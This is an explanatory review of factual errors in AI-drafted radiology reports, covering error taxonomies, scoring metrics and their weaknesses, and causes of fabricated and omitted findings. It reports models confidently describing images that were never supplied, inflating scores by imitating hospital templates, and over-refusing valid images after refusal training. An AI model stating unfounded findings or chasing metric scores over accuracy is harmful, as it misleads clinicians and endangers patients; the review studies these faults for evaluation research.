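# Factual errors in AI-written medical reports, and whether predicting the findings first reduces them

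## What is an AI-written medical report, and what counts as a factual error in it?

An AI-written medical report is a draft that a computer model produces from a medical image, in the form a doctor would use. The image may be a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices that form a three-dimensional picture. These models are called multimodal because they take in images as well as text. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, can then correct the draft instead of writing the whole report. How much time this saves depends on how often the draft is wrong. Many drafts describe abnormalities that the image does not show or leave out ones that it does.

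### What a report contains

The headings in radiologists' reports vary. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied one of the main research datasets, radiologists use templates that change over the years and that each doctor can override, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The "findings" section describes in prose what the image shows, such as the size of the heart, the state of the lungs, and any tubes or pacemakers. The "impression" briefly summarises whatever matters most at that moment. Many reports lack one or the other. To get one section per report to analyse, Johnson and colleagues took the impression where there was one (83.2% of reports), otherwise the findings section (12.2%), and otherwise the last section of the text.

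Except in the heading, "finding" means a single observation about the image, such as a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), with or without its location and severity.

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* that the Boston radiologists could view earlier scans beside the new one and had a brief note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination. Their reports therefore also comment on whether an enlarged heart or an effusion has changed since the last scan. A model that receives only the new image cannot detect such changes.

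### How a model drafts one

A typical system has two main parts, an image encoder and a language decoder. The encoder is a neural network that turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is in each region. The decoder is a language model that writes the text. A small network called the projector connects the two by converting the image features into the numerical format the decoder uses for words. CT-CHAT, a system for chest CT, has this design. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes it as an encoder named CT-CLIP joined through a learned projector to Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model.

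The decoder writes one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given the image features $v$ and the words already on the page. The probability of a whole report of $T$ words is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid v) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, v)$$

The model is trained on pairs of images and radiologists' reports to predict each word of a report from the image and the words before it. When it drafts a report for a new image, it predicts each word from the image and the words it has already written. This is end-to-end generation, meaning that the model produces the text directly from the image, without an explicit list of findings that someone could inspect.

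The pairs come from hospital archives, and three public collections recur in the research. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest X-ray images taken of 65,379 patients at the Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, with 227,835 reports. IU-Xray, also known as Open-I, is much smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from two hospital systems in Indiana, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. CT-RATE has 25,692 chest CT scans with reports from 21,304 patients, according to *RadAgent* (2026). *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) identifies their source as a single hospital, Istanbul Medipol University Mega Hospital.

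### One draft, six errors

Take an invented case. A patient has a first-ever chest X-ray. It shows a mildly enlarged heart, a small pleural effusion on the right, a nodule about 8 mm across in the left upper lung, and a fracture of the right sixth rib. A model drafts this:

> *Findings:* The heart is severely enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion, larger than on the previous examination. A 15 mm nodule lies in the left upper lung. There is a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung.
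>
> *Impression:* The left pleural effusion has grown. There is a new right pneumothorax.

The pneumothorax (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall) is a fabricated finding because the image does not show it. The draft omits the rib fracture, gives the wrong severity for the heart finding, and puts the effusion on the wrong side. The nodule is real, but its measurement is invented. The draft also reports that the effusion has grown, although the patient has no previous X-ray to compare it with. The impression, which a busy doctor may read first, repeats three of these six errors. Such errors can cause harm. For example, Wang and Li (2026) point out in *HalluCXR* that a fabricated pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest tube.

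Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, drew up another list of errors with three board-certified radiologists, partly from AI-generated reports that radiologists had annotated. They used it to plant realistic mistakes in correct reports, as material for building error-correcting software. Of their twelve categories, two (typing errors and words that sound alike) are typically human. The other ten are AI errors, and they match most of the list above. "False prediction" is the fabricated finding, and location, severity and measurement each have a category. Omission has a more serious counterpart, "false negation", in which the draft denies a finding that is present ("no rib fracture") instead of leaving it out. Three more categories cover errors about medical devices, such as reporting a breathing tube that the patient does not have. The last two are repetition and self-contradiction.

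The comparison with a non-existent scan is not among the twelve. Rao and colleagues set aside sentences about earlier scans as neutral, because a program cannot check them without the earlier record. They describe such references as a known fault of AI reports, but one that is easier to notice than a false finding. They also summarise an older scheme by Yu and colleagues, which uses two of its six categories for comparisons. The fault was common enough that other researchers built a dataset, CXR-PRO, by removing references to earlier examinations from the MIMIC-CXR reports.

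A report can also contain errors of certainty, as when a draft turns a possible pneumonia into a definite one. Four radiologists who marked up reports for *RadMatch* (2026) logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were additions, 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. The researchers had planted the errors, so these shares do not show how often models make each kind. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the additions insignificant.

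Wang and Li give a rough breakdown of the errors that models make unprompted. They ran six models on 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and counted 44,888 errors, of which 50.3% were fabrications, 30.2% were omissions, about 4% were wrong severities and about 3% were wrong locations. The shares for fabrications and omissions are probably a little high, since the count for one model covered only those two kinds, and the outputs include answers to yes-or-no and diagnostic questions as well as reports. Still, these were by far the most common errors, and most of the research concentrates on them.

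### Precision, recall and F1

To compare thousands of drafts, researchers use a program called a labeler to reduce each one to findings labels, which are machine-readable statements that a named finding is present or absent. MIMIC-CXR has 14 such labels and CT-RATE has 18. The researchers then check the draft's labels against those of the reference report, which a clinician wrote for the same image.

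Suppose that 10 of 20 X-rays show a pleural effusion, and a model reports one in all 10 and also in two of the others. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 10/12, or 0.83, and fabricated findings lower it. Recall is the share of real findings that the model reports, here 10/10, or 1, and omissions lower it. A second model that reports an effusion in 8 of the 10 and in none of the other X-rays has a precision of 8/8, or 1, and a recall of 8/10, or 0.8.

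Neither number is much use alone, because a model that declared an effusion in all 20 patients would have perfect recall. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of correctly reported findings, *FP* the number of fabrications and *FN* the number of omissions. The first model scores 0.91, the model that reports effusions less often scores 0.89, and the model that reports an effusion in every patient scores 0.67.

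With several findings there are two ways to average. Imagine a model with these results on a common finding and a rare one:

| | Correct | Fabricated | Omitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both pooled | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, (0.80 + 0.33)/2 = 0.57, so each type of finding counts equally. Micro-F1 pools the counts first, which gives 0.69, so common findings have more influence. The two scores can differ widely in practice because some findings are much more common than others. In the training portion of MIMIC-CXR, 23.3% of studies are labeled as showing a pleural effusion and 1.7% as showing a fracture. A model that never mentioned fractures would lose very little micro-F1, but its macro-F1 over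 14 labels could not exceed 13/14. An F1 score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing which average was used. *CT-GRAPH* (2025), which presents a report generator for chest CT, uses macro-F1.

Labels of this kind also miss errors in how a finding is described. In the invented draft above, the enlarged heart, the effusion and the nodule all count as correct because each is present in some form, even though the draft gets the severity, side or size of each one wrong. With one fabrication and one omission, precision and recall are both 3/4.

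### The dispute over "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls these errors hallucinations, but researchers disagree on which errors the word covers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use it most broadly, for any misleading medical content that a model generates. Wang and Li include omissions. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, exclude them. They study AI-processed scans, not report text, and define a hallucination as a realistic abnormality that the AI has made up; they call a vanished lesion an "illusion". Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, call an error a hallucination in *Hallucinations in medical devices* if it is plausible to the person using the device,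 whether or not it does any harm. The missing rib fracture is a hallucination to Wang and Li and, by analogy, an illusion in Xia's scheme. Under the FDA researchers' definition, it depends on whether the reader finds the error plausible. A press release from RSNA (2026), the North American radiologists' society, describes another proposal, which sorts the errors by whether they come from unsound reasoning or from irrelevant or misleading inputs.

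In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) re-examined his earlier comparison of two prompts on 30 MIMIC-CXR studies and withdrew its headline claim that one of the prompts reduced hallucinations. One reason was a software fault that had sent one model the same prompt under both names. The other was that nobody had checked the drafts against the images. The comparison had instead matched labels from the drafts against labels from the radiologists' reports, and these can disagree even when the draft says nothing false about the patient. The radiologist may have left out or hedged a visible finding, or the labeler may have misread the draft. When Kozłowski counted the drafts' "uncertain" findings as present, the direction of the prompt comparison reversed for one model family. He prefers to call such disagreements "automated report-label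 discordance".

The project was tiny and badly flawed, as its author insists, but the argument does not depend on its numbers. If the radiologist in the invented case had missed the rib fracture and the model had caught it, the comparison would have scored a true statement as a fabrication. Some scoring schemes define fabrication this way. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) counts anything in the draft that is absent from the reference report as a fabrication, even a normal structure that the radiologist did not mention, although it treats such additions as insignificant.

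Kozłowski's term is exact but too clumsy to replace the everyday one. "Fabricated finding" and "omission" are clearer than "hallucination", as long as both are defined by what the image shows. A score against a reference report then estimates the number of each, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Someone has to look at the image again to confirm whether a particular finding was fabricated or omitted.

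Findings-first generation is meant to reduce factual errors by having the model predict an explicit set of findings and then write the report from that set. The question is whether these reports contain fewer fabricated findings and omissions than reports written directly from the image.

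## How are factual errors counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Radiologists rarely have time to count errors in thousands of drafts, so researchers use programs to count them. The programs differ in which errors they detect, and several give fairly good scores to a stock report that isn't based on the image.

The oldest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, compare only wording. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five report generators for chest CT. SAMF had the highest ROUGE-L (0.388) but the lowest macro-F1 for findings (0.097). Most researchers therefore also use measures that compare medical content.

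### Labels from a fixed list

The usual labeler for chest X-ray reports is CheXbert, a language model that classifies text. It covers 14 labels: twelve abnormalities, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". For every label except "No Finding", it outputs positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means the report does not mention the finding. A finding that is positive only in the draft counts as a fabrication, and one that is positive only in the reference report counts as an omission. Scoring schemes commonly treat negative and blank alike, so wrongly ruling out a fracture scores the same as failing to mention it.

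In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) first trained the labeler to imitate CheXpert, an older program with hand-written rules. They then trained it on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, plus paraphrases made by machine-translating those reports into German and back. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, it reached an average F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for one radiologist scored against another. This F1 also gives credit for recognizing negative and uncertain mentions. CheXbert scored 0.940 on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but 0.664 on lung lesions, 0.640 on "No Finding" and 0.534 on "Pleural Other". Macro-F1 gives these unreliable labels the same weight as the reliable ones.

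The result also depends on which labels researchers count. Some report F1 over all 14 labels and others over five common ones, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. "No Finding" differs from the other labels because it is positive when they are not. When Kozłowski removed it from his comparison of two prompts, the ranking of the prompts reversed for one model family.

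For chest CT, the standard tool is a classifier called RadBERT, which covers the 18 labels of CT-RATE. It treats any finding the report does not mention as normal (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2025, *CRG Score*). The usual procedure, described in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (2026), is to generate the reports, extract 18 yes-or-no labels from each, and compute macro-F1 against the dataset's labels. On the radiologists' own reports the classifier reaches a macro-F1 of 0.982, which the paper takes as confirmation that the classifier is not a bottleneck. But RadBERT also extracted the dataset's labels, as *CT-AGRG* (2024) notes, so the figure mainly shows that the classifier can reproduce its own labels.

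Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the procedure is nominally the same. *Curriculum-Driven* reports a macro-F1 of 0.287 for CT-CHAT, whereas Hamamci and colleagues report 0.184 and Maye-Lasserre and colleagues report 0.189. The raw counts that Hamamci and colleagues publish give a micro-F1 of 0.281, so the 0.287 may be a micro average mislabeled as a macro average, though different scans or settings could also explain the higher score.

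### Measures without a fixed list

RadGraph F1 compares all the observations and body parts in the two reports. The underlying tool comes from *RadGraph* (2021). Radiologists marked 14,579 "entities" and 10,889 "relations" in 500 reports, and the researchers trained a program to do the same. According to *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022), an entity is a body part or an observation, and each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation connects two entities when one modifies, is located at, or suggests the other.

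The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* gives the scoring steps. The program turns each report into a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. It counts the nodes that match in wording and type, then the edges that match in end points and type. It computes one F1 score for nodes and another for edges, then averages the two.

In the invented case, the draft put a small right pleural effusion on the left. In simplified form, the correct phrase contains four entities (*small*, *right*, *pleural*, *effusion*) and three relations (*small* modifies *effusion*, *right* modifies *pleural*, *effusion* lies at *pleural*). The draft matches three of the four entities and two of the three relations, so it scores (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71. The wording has to match too, so "enlarged heart" gets no credit as a match for "cardiomegaly", the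 medical term for the same thing.

The extraction program also makes mistakes. Its F1 on relations was 0.82 for MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.73 for reports from the CheXpert dataset. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* infers that even a perfectly faithful draft would score well below 1. That is plausible if the draft is worded differently from the reference report, but an exact copy would score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes on both texts.

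RadFact compares a draft report with a reference report sentence by sentence. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3, a general language model, ten worked examples and asked it whether each report supports each sentence of the other. Logical precision is the share of the draft's sentences that the reference supports, so fabrications lower it. Logical recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the draft supports, so omissions lower it. Their own X-ray model, MAIRA-2, had a logical precision of 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR, though the unsupported sentences were not necessarily false.

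RadCliQ is designed to predict how many errors a radiologist would count, so a lower score is better. It combines BLEU, RadGraph F1, BERTScore (which measures similarity of meaning), and a comparison of CheXbert's internal representations of the two reports. Yu and colleagues developed it after comparing older measures with radiologists' judgements. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, they found that BLEU and F1 over CheXpert labels tracked those judgements poorly, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 did better.

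GREEN uses a language model as a judge. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 list the differences between 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller model on its answers. The judge counts six kinds of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with earlier scans that the reference lacks, and comparisons that the draft lacks. It separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones and lists the findings on which the two reports agree. The score is

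$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and it is zero if nothing matches.

Ostmeier and colleagues checked GREEN on 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. Its rank correlation with the radiologists' totals was 0.63, against 0.61 for RadCliQ, 0.57 for RadGraph F1 and 0.35 for BLEU. GREEN was much less reliable on individual kinds of error. Its accuracy against the average radiologist's count was 34% for false findings and 38% for missing ones. It did even worse on CT. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, the X-ray version was off by 5.3 errors on average, and further training on other kinds of scan reduced this only to 3.1.

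| Measure | Does it separate fabrications from omissions? | Effect of putting a right-sided effusion on the left |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert and CT-RATE labels | In precision and recall, but not in F1 | None |
| RadGraph F1 | No | Loses part of the credit |
| RadFact | Yes | One unsupported sentence in each direction |
| RadCliQ | No | Worse score |
| GREEN | In the error counts, but not in the score | One location error |

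Label scores miss many errors about which side of the body a finding is on. In *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026) looked at 901 cases in which the reference placed a finding on one side and their model's report included that finding. In 51% of these cases, the model's report placed it on both sides. These errors did not lower the label score.

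### Reports that ignore the image

In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) scored three kinds of report that do not depend on the image: the same normal report every time, the most common report in the training data, and a random training report. They compared these with ten existing generators and with CheXTR, their own findings-first system. Each model received one frontal X-ray per examination. The table shows the three image-independent reports beside two of the existing generators, MedGemma (a general medical model) and CheXOne (a model specialized for chest X-rays).

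| | MIMIC-CXR: GREEN | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | OpenI: GREEN | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.040 |
| Most common report | 0.188 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.649 | 0.420 | 0.040 |
| Random report | 0.142 | 0.238 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| MedGemma | 0.280 | 0.458 | 0.232 | 0.649 | 0.491 | 0.190 |
| CheXOne | 0.317 | 0.592 | 0.339 | 0.608 | 0.549 | 0.268 |

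On OpenI, no model scored higher on GREEN than the most common training report. MedGemma tied with it at 0.649, and every other model scored lower. When the models received all available views of each patient, Qwen3.5 reached 0.669.

Micro-F1 can also overrate a trivial report. The always-normal report gets 0.420 on OpenI, apparently from "No Finding" alone. Macro-F1 reveals trivial reports most clearly. The same report gets a macro-F1 of only 0.040, which is the average across 14 labels when one scores about 0.56 and the other 13 score zero.

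These baselines also affect how to read results on a new dataset. MAIRA-2's logical precision was 52.9% on MIMIC-CXR but 71% on IU-Xray (the same collection as OpenI), which it had never trained on. Bannur and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the model generalises well. But a constant normal report also scores far higher on OpenI than on MIMIC-CXR, at least on GREEN, so part of the difference may reflect healthier patients.

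The same problem arises in CT. In the counts that Hamamci and colleagues report for CT-RATE, only 10,535 of 54,702 labels are positive. A report that always said "normal" would therefore be right on 80.7% of labels, which is better than three of the four generators they tested (78.6% to 79.1%). They propose a score, CRG, that gives no advantage to either extreme. With $A$ positive labels out of $T$, each correct finding earns $w$ points, each omission costs $w$ and each fabrication costs 1:

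$$w = \frac{T-A}{2A}, \qquad s = w\,TP - w\,FN - FP, \qquad \text{CRG} = \frac{wA}{2wA - s}$$

A report that calls everything normal and one that marks every abnormality as present both get $s = -wA$, and so a CRG of 1/3. On CT-RATE $w$ is about 2.1, so CRG penalizes an omission roughly twice as much as a fabrication. The best of the four generators, CT-CHAT, scored 0.368, barely above 1/3.

The realistic maximum can also be well below 1. Seibold and colleagues gave their report-writing language model the findings from the reference report, so it had nothing to detect. On MIMIC-CXR, its reports scored 0.494 on GREEN and 0.825 on micro-F1. The best GREEN score from a single image was 0.320, about 65% of the score reached when the findings were supplied.

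### Credit for normal statements

A stock report does well on GREEN because its normal statements can count as matched findings. Suppose a reference report contains eight normal statements and one pleural effusion. A draft that repeats the normal statements but misses the effusion scores 8/(8 + 1), or 0.89, if the judge lists all eight as matched findings.

Lee and colleagues tested this effect directly on CT-RATE. Many reports in the collection begin with one of a few stock openings, and each opening tends to come with its own set of normal statements. Their model first answers yes or no for each of the 18 findings, then writes a short structured description, and then the report. For 1,922 of the 3,039 scans, the researchers held the answers and description fixed, supplied the usual opening sentence of the reference report's template, and let the model write the rest. They chose templates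 whose openings mention none of the 18 findings, so the sentence did not reveal the diagnosis.

Over all 3,039 scans, GREEN rose from 0.469 to 0.517, a gain of 0.047 before rounding. Macro-F1, computed on a slightly smaller set that excluded non-chest scans, changed by only 0.0012. Of the items that GREEN matched in the model's ordinary reports, 88% were statements of normality. By comparison, the best system in Seibold's MIMIC-CXR comparison scored 0.040 higher than MedGemma on GREEN. A gain of that size could come from matching the hospital's style.

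Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments that separated style from findings more sharply. In the first, they told a version of the model which template the reference used and kept its yes-or-no answers fixed. On the scans for which the model received this information, a newer version of RadGraph F1 rose from 0.248 to 0.420, while macro-F1 over all scans changed by 0.0002. In the second, they corrected a related model's structured description so that it contained the reference's findings. Macro-F1 rose from 0.540 to 0.959, but the measures of text agreement changed only modestly.

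Normal statements are useful, since a doctor may need to know that there is no pneumothorax, but they are easy to get right by default. One remedy is to score abnormalities separately. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* does this with a version of RadFact that leaves out normal statements.

### Errors in the labels

Label scores avoid most of the problem with normal statements, but every mistake the labeler makes affects them. To study this effect, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, a diagnostic model of known accuracy and a language-model labeler that sometimes misread the reports. They then scored the diagnostic model against the labeler's output as if it were the truth.

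The labeler's false positives lower measured recall most when a finding is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a finding and that the diagnostic model is perfect. The labeler recognises all 1,000 but has a specificity of 90%, so it also wrongly labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as positive, making 1,900 positive labels in total. The model reports the finding only in the 1,000 real cases, so its measured recall is 1,000/1,900, or 53%, and it appears to have omitted 900 findings. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but its results section gives it for 90%, which matches the arithmetic. At 95% the measured recall would be 69%.) If 3,000 patients had the finding, measured recall at 90% specificity would be 81%.

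Many findings in these datasets are much rarer than one in ten. In MIMIC-CXR, 1.7% of training studies are labeled as showing a fracture. If that were the true rate, even a labeler with 99% specificity would make a perfect model's recall appear to be about 63%. If the labeler instead misses real findings, the model's correct statements look like fabrications.

The simulation is simple, with invented patients and random labeler errors. But real labelers tend to fail on particular phrases, and a model can learn those failures.

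### The same labeler for training and testing

Smit and colleagues found that CheXpert misread "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as reporting a fracture. Radiologists may well use such phrases mostly for patients who have had a fall. If so, a model trained on CheXpert's labels could learn to declare fractures in patients who look as if they have fallen, and a test that uses CheXpert's labels would count those statements as correct. In the simulated example, a model that reproduced all the labeler's mistakes would have a recall of 100%, while the model that was always right would have 53%.

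This circularity could bias comparisons between findings-first and end-to-end generation. Findings-first models usually learn directly from findings labels, while end-to-end models learn from the report text and so are less likely to pick up a labeler's mistakes. If the same labeler then scores both, the findings-first model may score higher without describing the image more accurately. The risk is clear on CT-RATE, where RadBERT supplied the labels and also scores the drafts. It would increase if developers used CRG as a training reward, as Hamamci and colleagues suggest, because the model would then be trained on the measure used to test it.

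Using a different labeler reduces the problem if it makes different mistakes. CheXbert is only partly independent of CheXpert because it was first trained to imitate CheXpert. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports scores from both CheXbert and a second labeler, which was built from the language model DeepSeek because CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own dataset. CheXTR's training labels came from a language model that had learned from Claude's separate reading of the test reports. CheXbert is therefore a fairly independent check on CheXTR, but scoring CheXTR against Claude's reading is not.

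An external test set helps with another kind of shared error, the reporting habits of one hospital, but it does not remove the labeler's mistakes if the labeler stays the same. *RadAgent* applies the CT-RATE classifier to reports for RadChestCT, a separate chest CT collection. *NV-Reason-CT* instead uses RadChestCT's own labels, after dropping one CT-RATE category and merging two others so that the two label lists match. This is a stronger check, although RadChestCT's labels also come from reports rather than images.

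The best protection against label errors is to have radiologists label the images directly. When radiologists label reports instead, as they did with the 687 in the CheXbert test, their labels correct misreadings of the text but cannot reveal a fracture that the original report missed. For VinDr-CXR, radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities on the X-rays, and Seibold and colleagues used its 3,000 test images to check which findings the generators had named. Only 949 of those images contain a box, so there are few examples of rare findings, where label errors do the most damage.

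## Why do these models state findings that are not there and omit ones that are?

Only some of the errors occur because the encoder failed to capture an abnormality. A report generator learns by predicting radiologists' text, much of which it can predict without relying on the image. Some of that text describes things that no single image shows. The decoder can also leave out abnormalities that are recoverable from the model's own image features.

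### Describing images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how far general-purpose models can get on language patterns alone by asking them about images without attaching any. The 200 questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds and licence plates. GPT-5 judged whether each answer admitted that the image was missing or expressed any doubt. The paper calls an answer that does neither a mirage. On average, the models, which included GPT-5 itself, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

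When no image was supplied, the models described some invented images as normal and others as abnormal. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a findings section and an impression that described clear lungs and no acute abnormality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked about a photograph of the retina, described haemorrhages and yellowish deposits typical of diabetic eye disease. An answer like GPT-5's would omit a pneumothorax if an X-ray showing one had failed to upload, while an answer like Gemini's would fabricate disease if the patient's eye was healthy.

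The researchers then prompted Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of skin moles. Each time, they falsely told the model that an image was attached and asked for a description and a diagnosis. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single results, but diseases were more common in total, including emergencies such as heart attacks. The test used one model and a misleading prompt, so other models may not show this skew towards disease.

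Models can answer many standard test questions without seeing the image. With the images removed from six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. A small text-only model, trained on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, beat radiologists by more than 10% on held-out questions. Evidently the wording of the questions gives away many of the answers. A report generator receives no such questions, but the words it has already written can give it similar clues. Once a draft mentions an enlarged heart and congested lungs, the model is likely to add an effusion, whatever the image shows.

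Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical reason why training tolerates this. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The training loss measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains. For the best possible model that uses the image, it is $H(A \mid Q,V)$. For the best possible model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

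$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When the question makes the answer easy to guess, this quantity is small and the loss barely distinguishes the two models.

Suppose that every chest X-ray report stated whether there was a fracture, and that 1.7% of patients had one, as in the MIMIC-CXR training labels. A model that recognised every fracture would have a loss only 0.12 bits per report lower than a model that ignored the image and always put the probability at 1.7%. For pleural effusion, at 23.3%, the difference would be 0.78 bits. Predicting which of two equally common phrasings a radiologist will use for a normal finding lowers the loss by 1 bit. So if the phrasing is predictable, learning the hospital's style lowers the loss more than learning what a fracture looks like.

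Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn to decline to answer in those cases. They suggest that a model instead answers as if it had seen the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. Images often enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the answers skew towards disease.

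They tested the idea by training models to refuse when an image was blank or wrong. Across 15 runs with ten base models, the rate of mirages on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also made one of the models, which was trained four times, refuse to answer for roughly 3.5% to 25% of valid images. A trial run that used only a loss term rewarding the right image over wrong ones left the mirage rate almost unchanged, so the lack of such training examples seems to be the more direct cause of mirages. These experiments used questions, though, and don't show how often a model neglects a valid image when it writes a report.

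In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour with the image present. They labeled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. On radiology questions, a simple classifier using the internal activations of two models distinguished the two kinds of answer 72% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. It was right 96% to 97% of the time when it used the difference between two matched answers.

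The labels are only a proxy, because a model may use the image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues also hypothesize two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from text patterns alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there. If they are right, cleaning up the training text would help only with the first kind.

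### Comparisons with scans the model never received

A model that sees only the current X-ray cannot predict the comparisons that radiologists make with earlier ones. It can learn how often such comparisons occur but not when they are true, so it inserts phrases like "new from prior exam" where they sound natural.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) found that 43.0% of reports from an early system called RadTex referred to earlier studies. When they deleted the training sentences that contained "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model, these invented references fell by 99.8%. F1 on CheXpert labels also fell by 4.0%, perhaps because the deleted sentences had also described real findings.

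The 99.8% figure is somewhat inflated, since the program that picked the sentences to delete also counted the references that remained. A sample report from the final model still describes the outline of the central chest as "stable" and mentions a "residual" effusion, words that both imply an earlier scan.

An alternative to deleting sentences is to supply the missing information during training, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*. They trained one version of MedGemma on single X-rays and another with additional views, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and up to two earlier studies. They then tested both versions without any of this context and counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 terms such as "new", "unchanged" or "worsened".

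| | Trained on the image alone | Trained with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings sections with a comparison term | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impressions with a comparison term | 43.8% | 25.8% |

A model that receives earlier studies in training can learn to associate comparisons with them. This learning was incomplete, since a quarter of the impressions still contained one of the comparison terms. The count is rough, though, because a term like "increased" can also describe how dense the lung looks on a single X-ray. On the main test set for findings sections, both versions had almost the same accuracy score (0.402 and 0.406), so the drop in comparisons did not come from a general improvement in reading the images.

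### What next-word training rewards

Next-word training also penalises correct statements that come at the wrong point. Suppose a reference report describes the heart, then the bones, then a pleural effusion. If the model predicts the effusion straight after the heart, the loss rises even though the finding is correct. The order makes no difference to the patient, so *SDR* (2026), which proposes a different training reward, treats each section of a report as an unordered set of sentences.

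Order affects some evaluation scores in the same way. *Thought Graph Traversal for Test-time Scaling in Chest X-ray VLLMs* (2025) found that changing only the order in which a model worked through the organs strongly affected how closely its wording matched the reference. This means that part of what the model learns from each report is how the hospital arranges its reports, though the arrangement doesn't make a report false.

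Models have more difficulty learning from what a report omits than from what it states. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary report training leaves the decision to mention a finding implicit in the probability of the text that describes it. If a reference report doesn't mention a hernia, it contains no word from which the model could learn that there is no hernia.

The way a model selects words can then turn moderate uncertainty about a finding into an omission. Many generators always select the most probable next word. Suppose a model gives each of ten patients a 30% chance of having a nodule, and three of them have one. If the only alternative is a sentence saying that the lungs are clear, the model will write that sentence in all ten reports and miss all three nodules, even though its probabilities were accurate.

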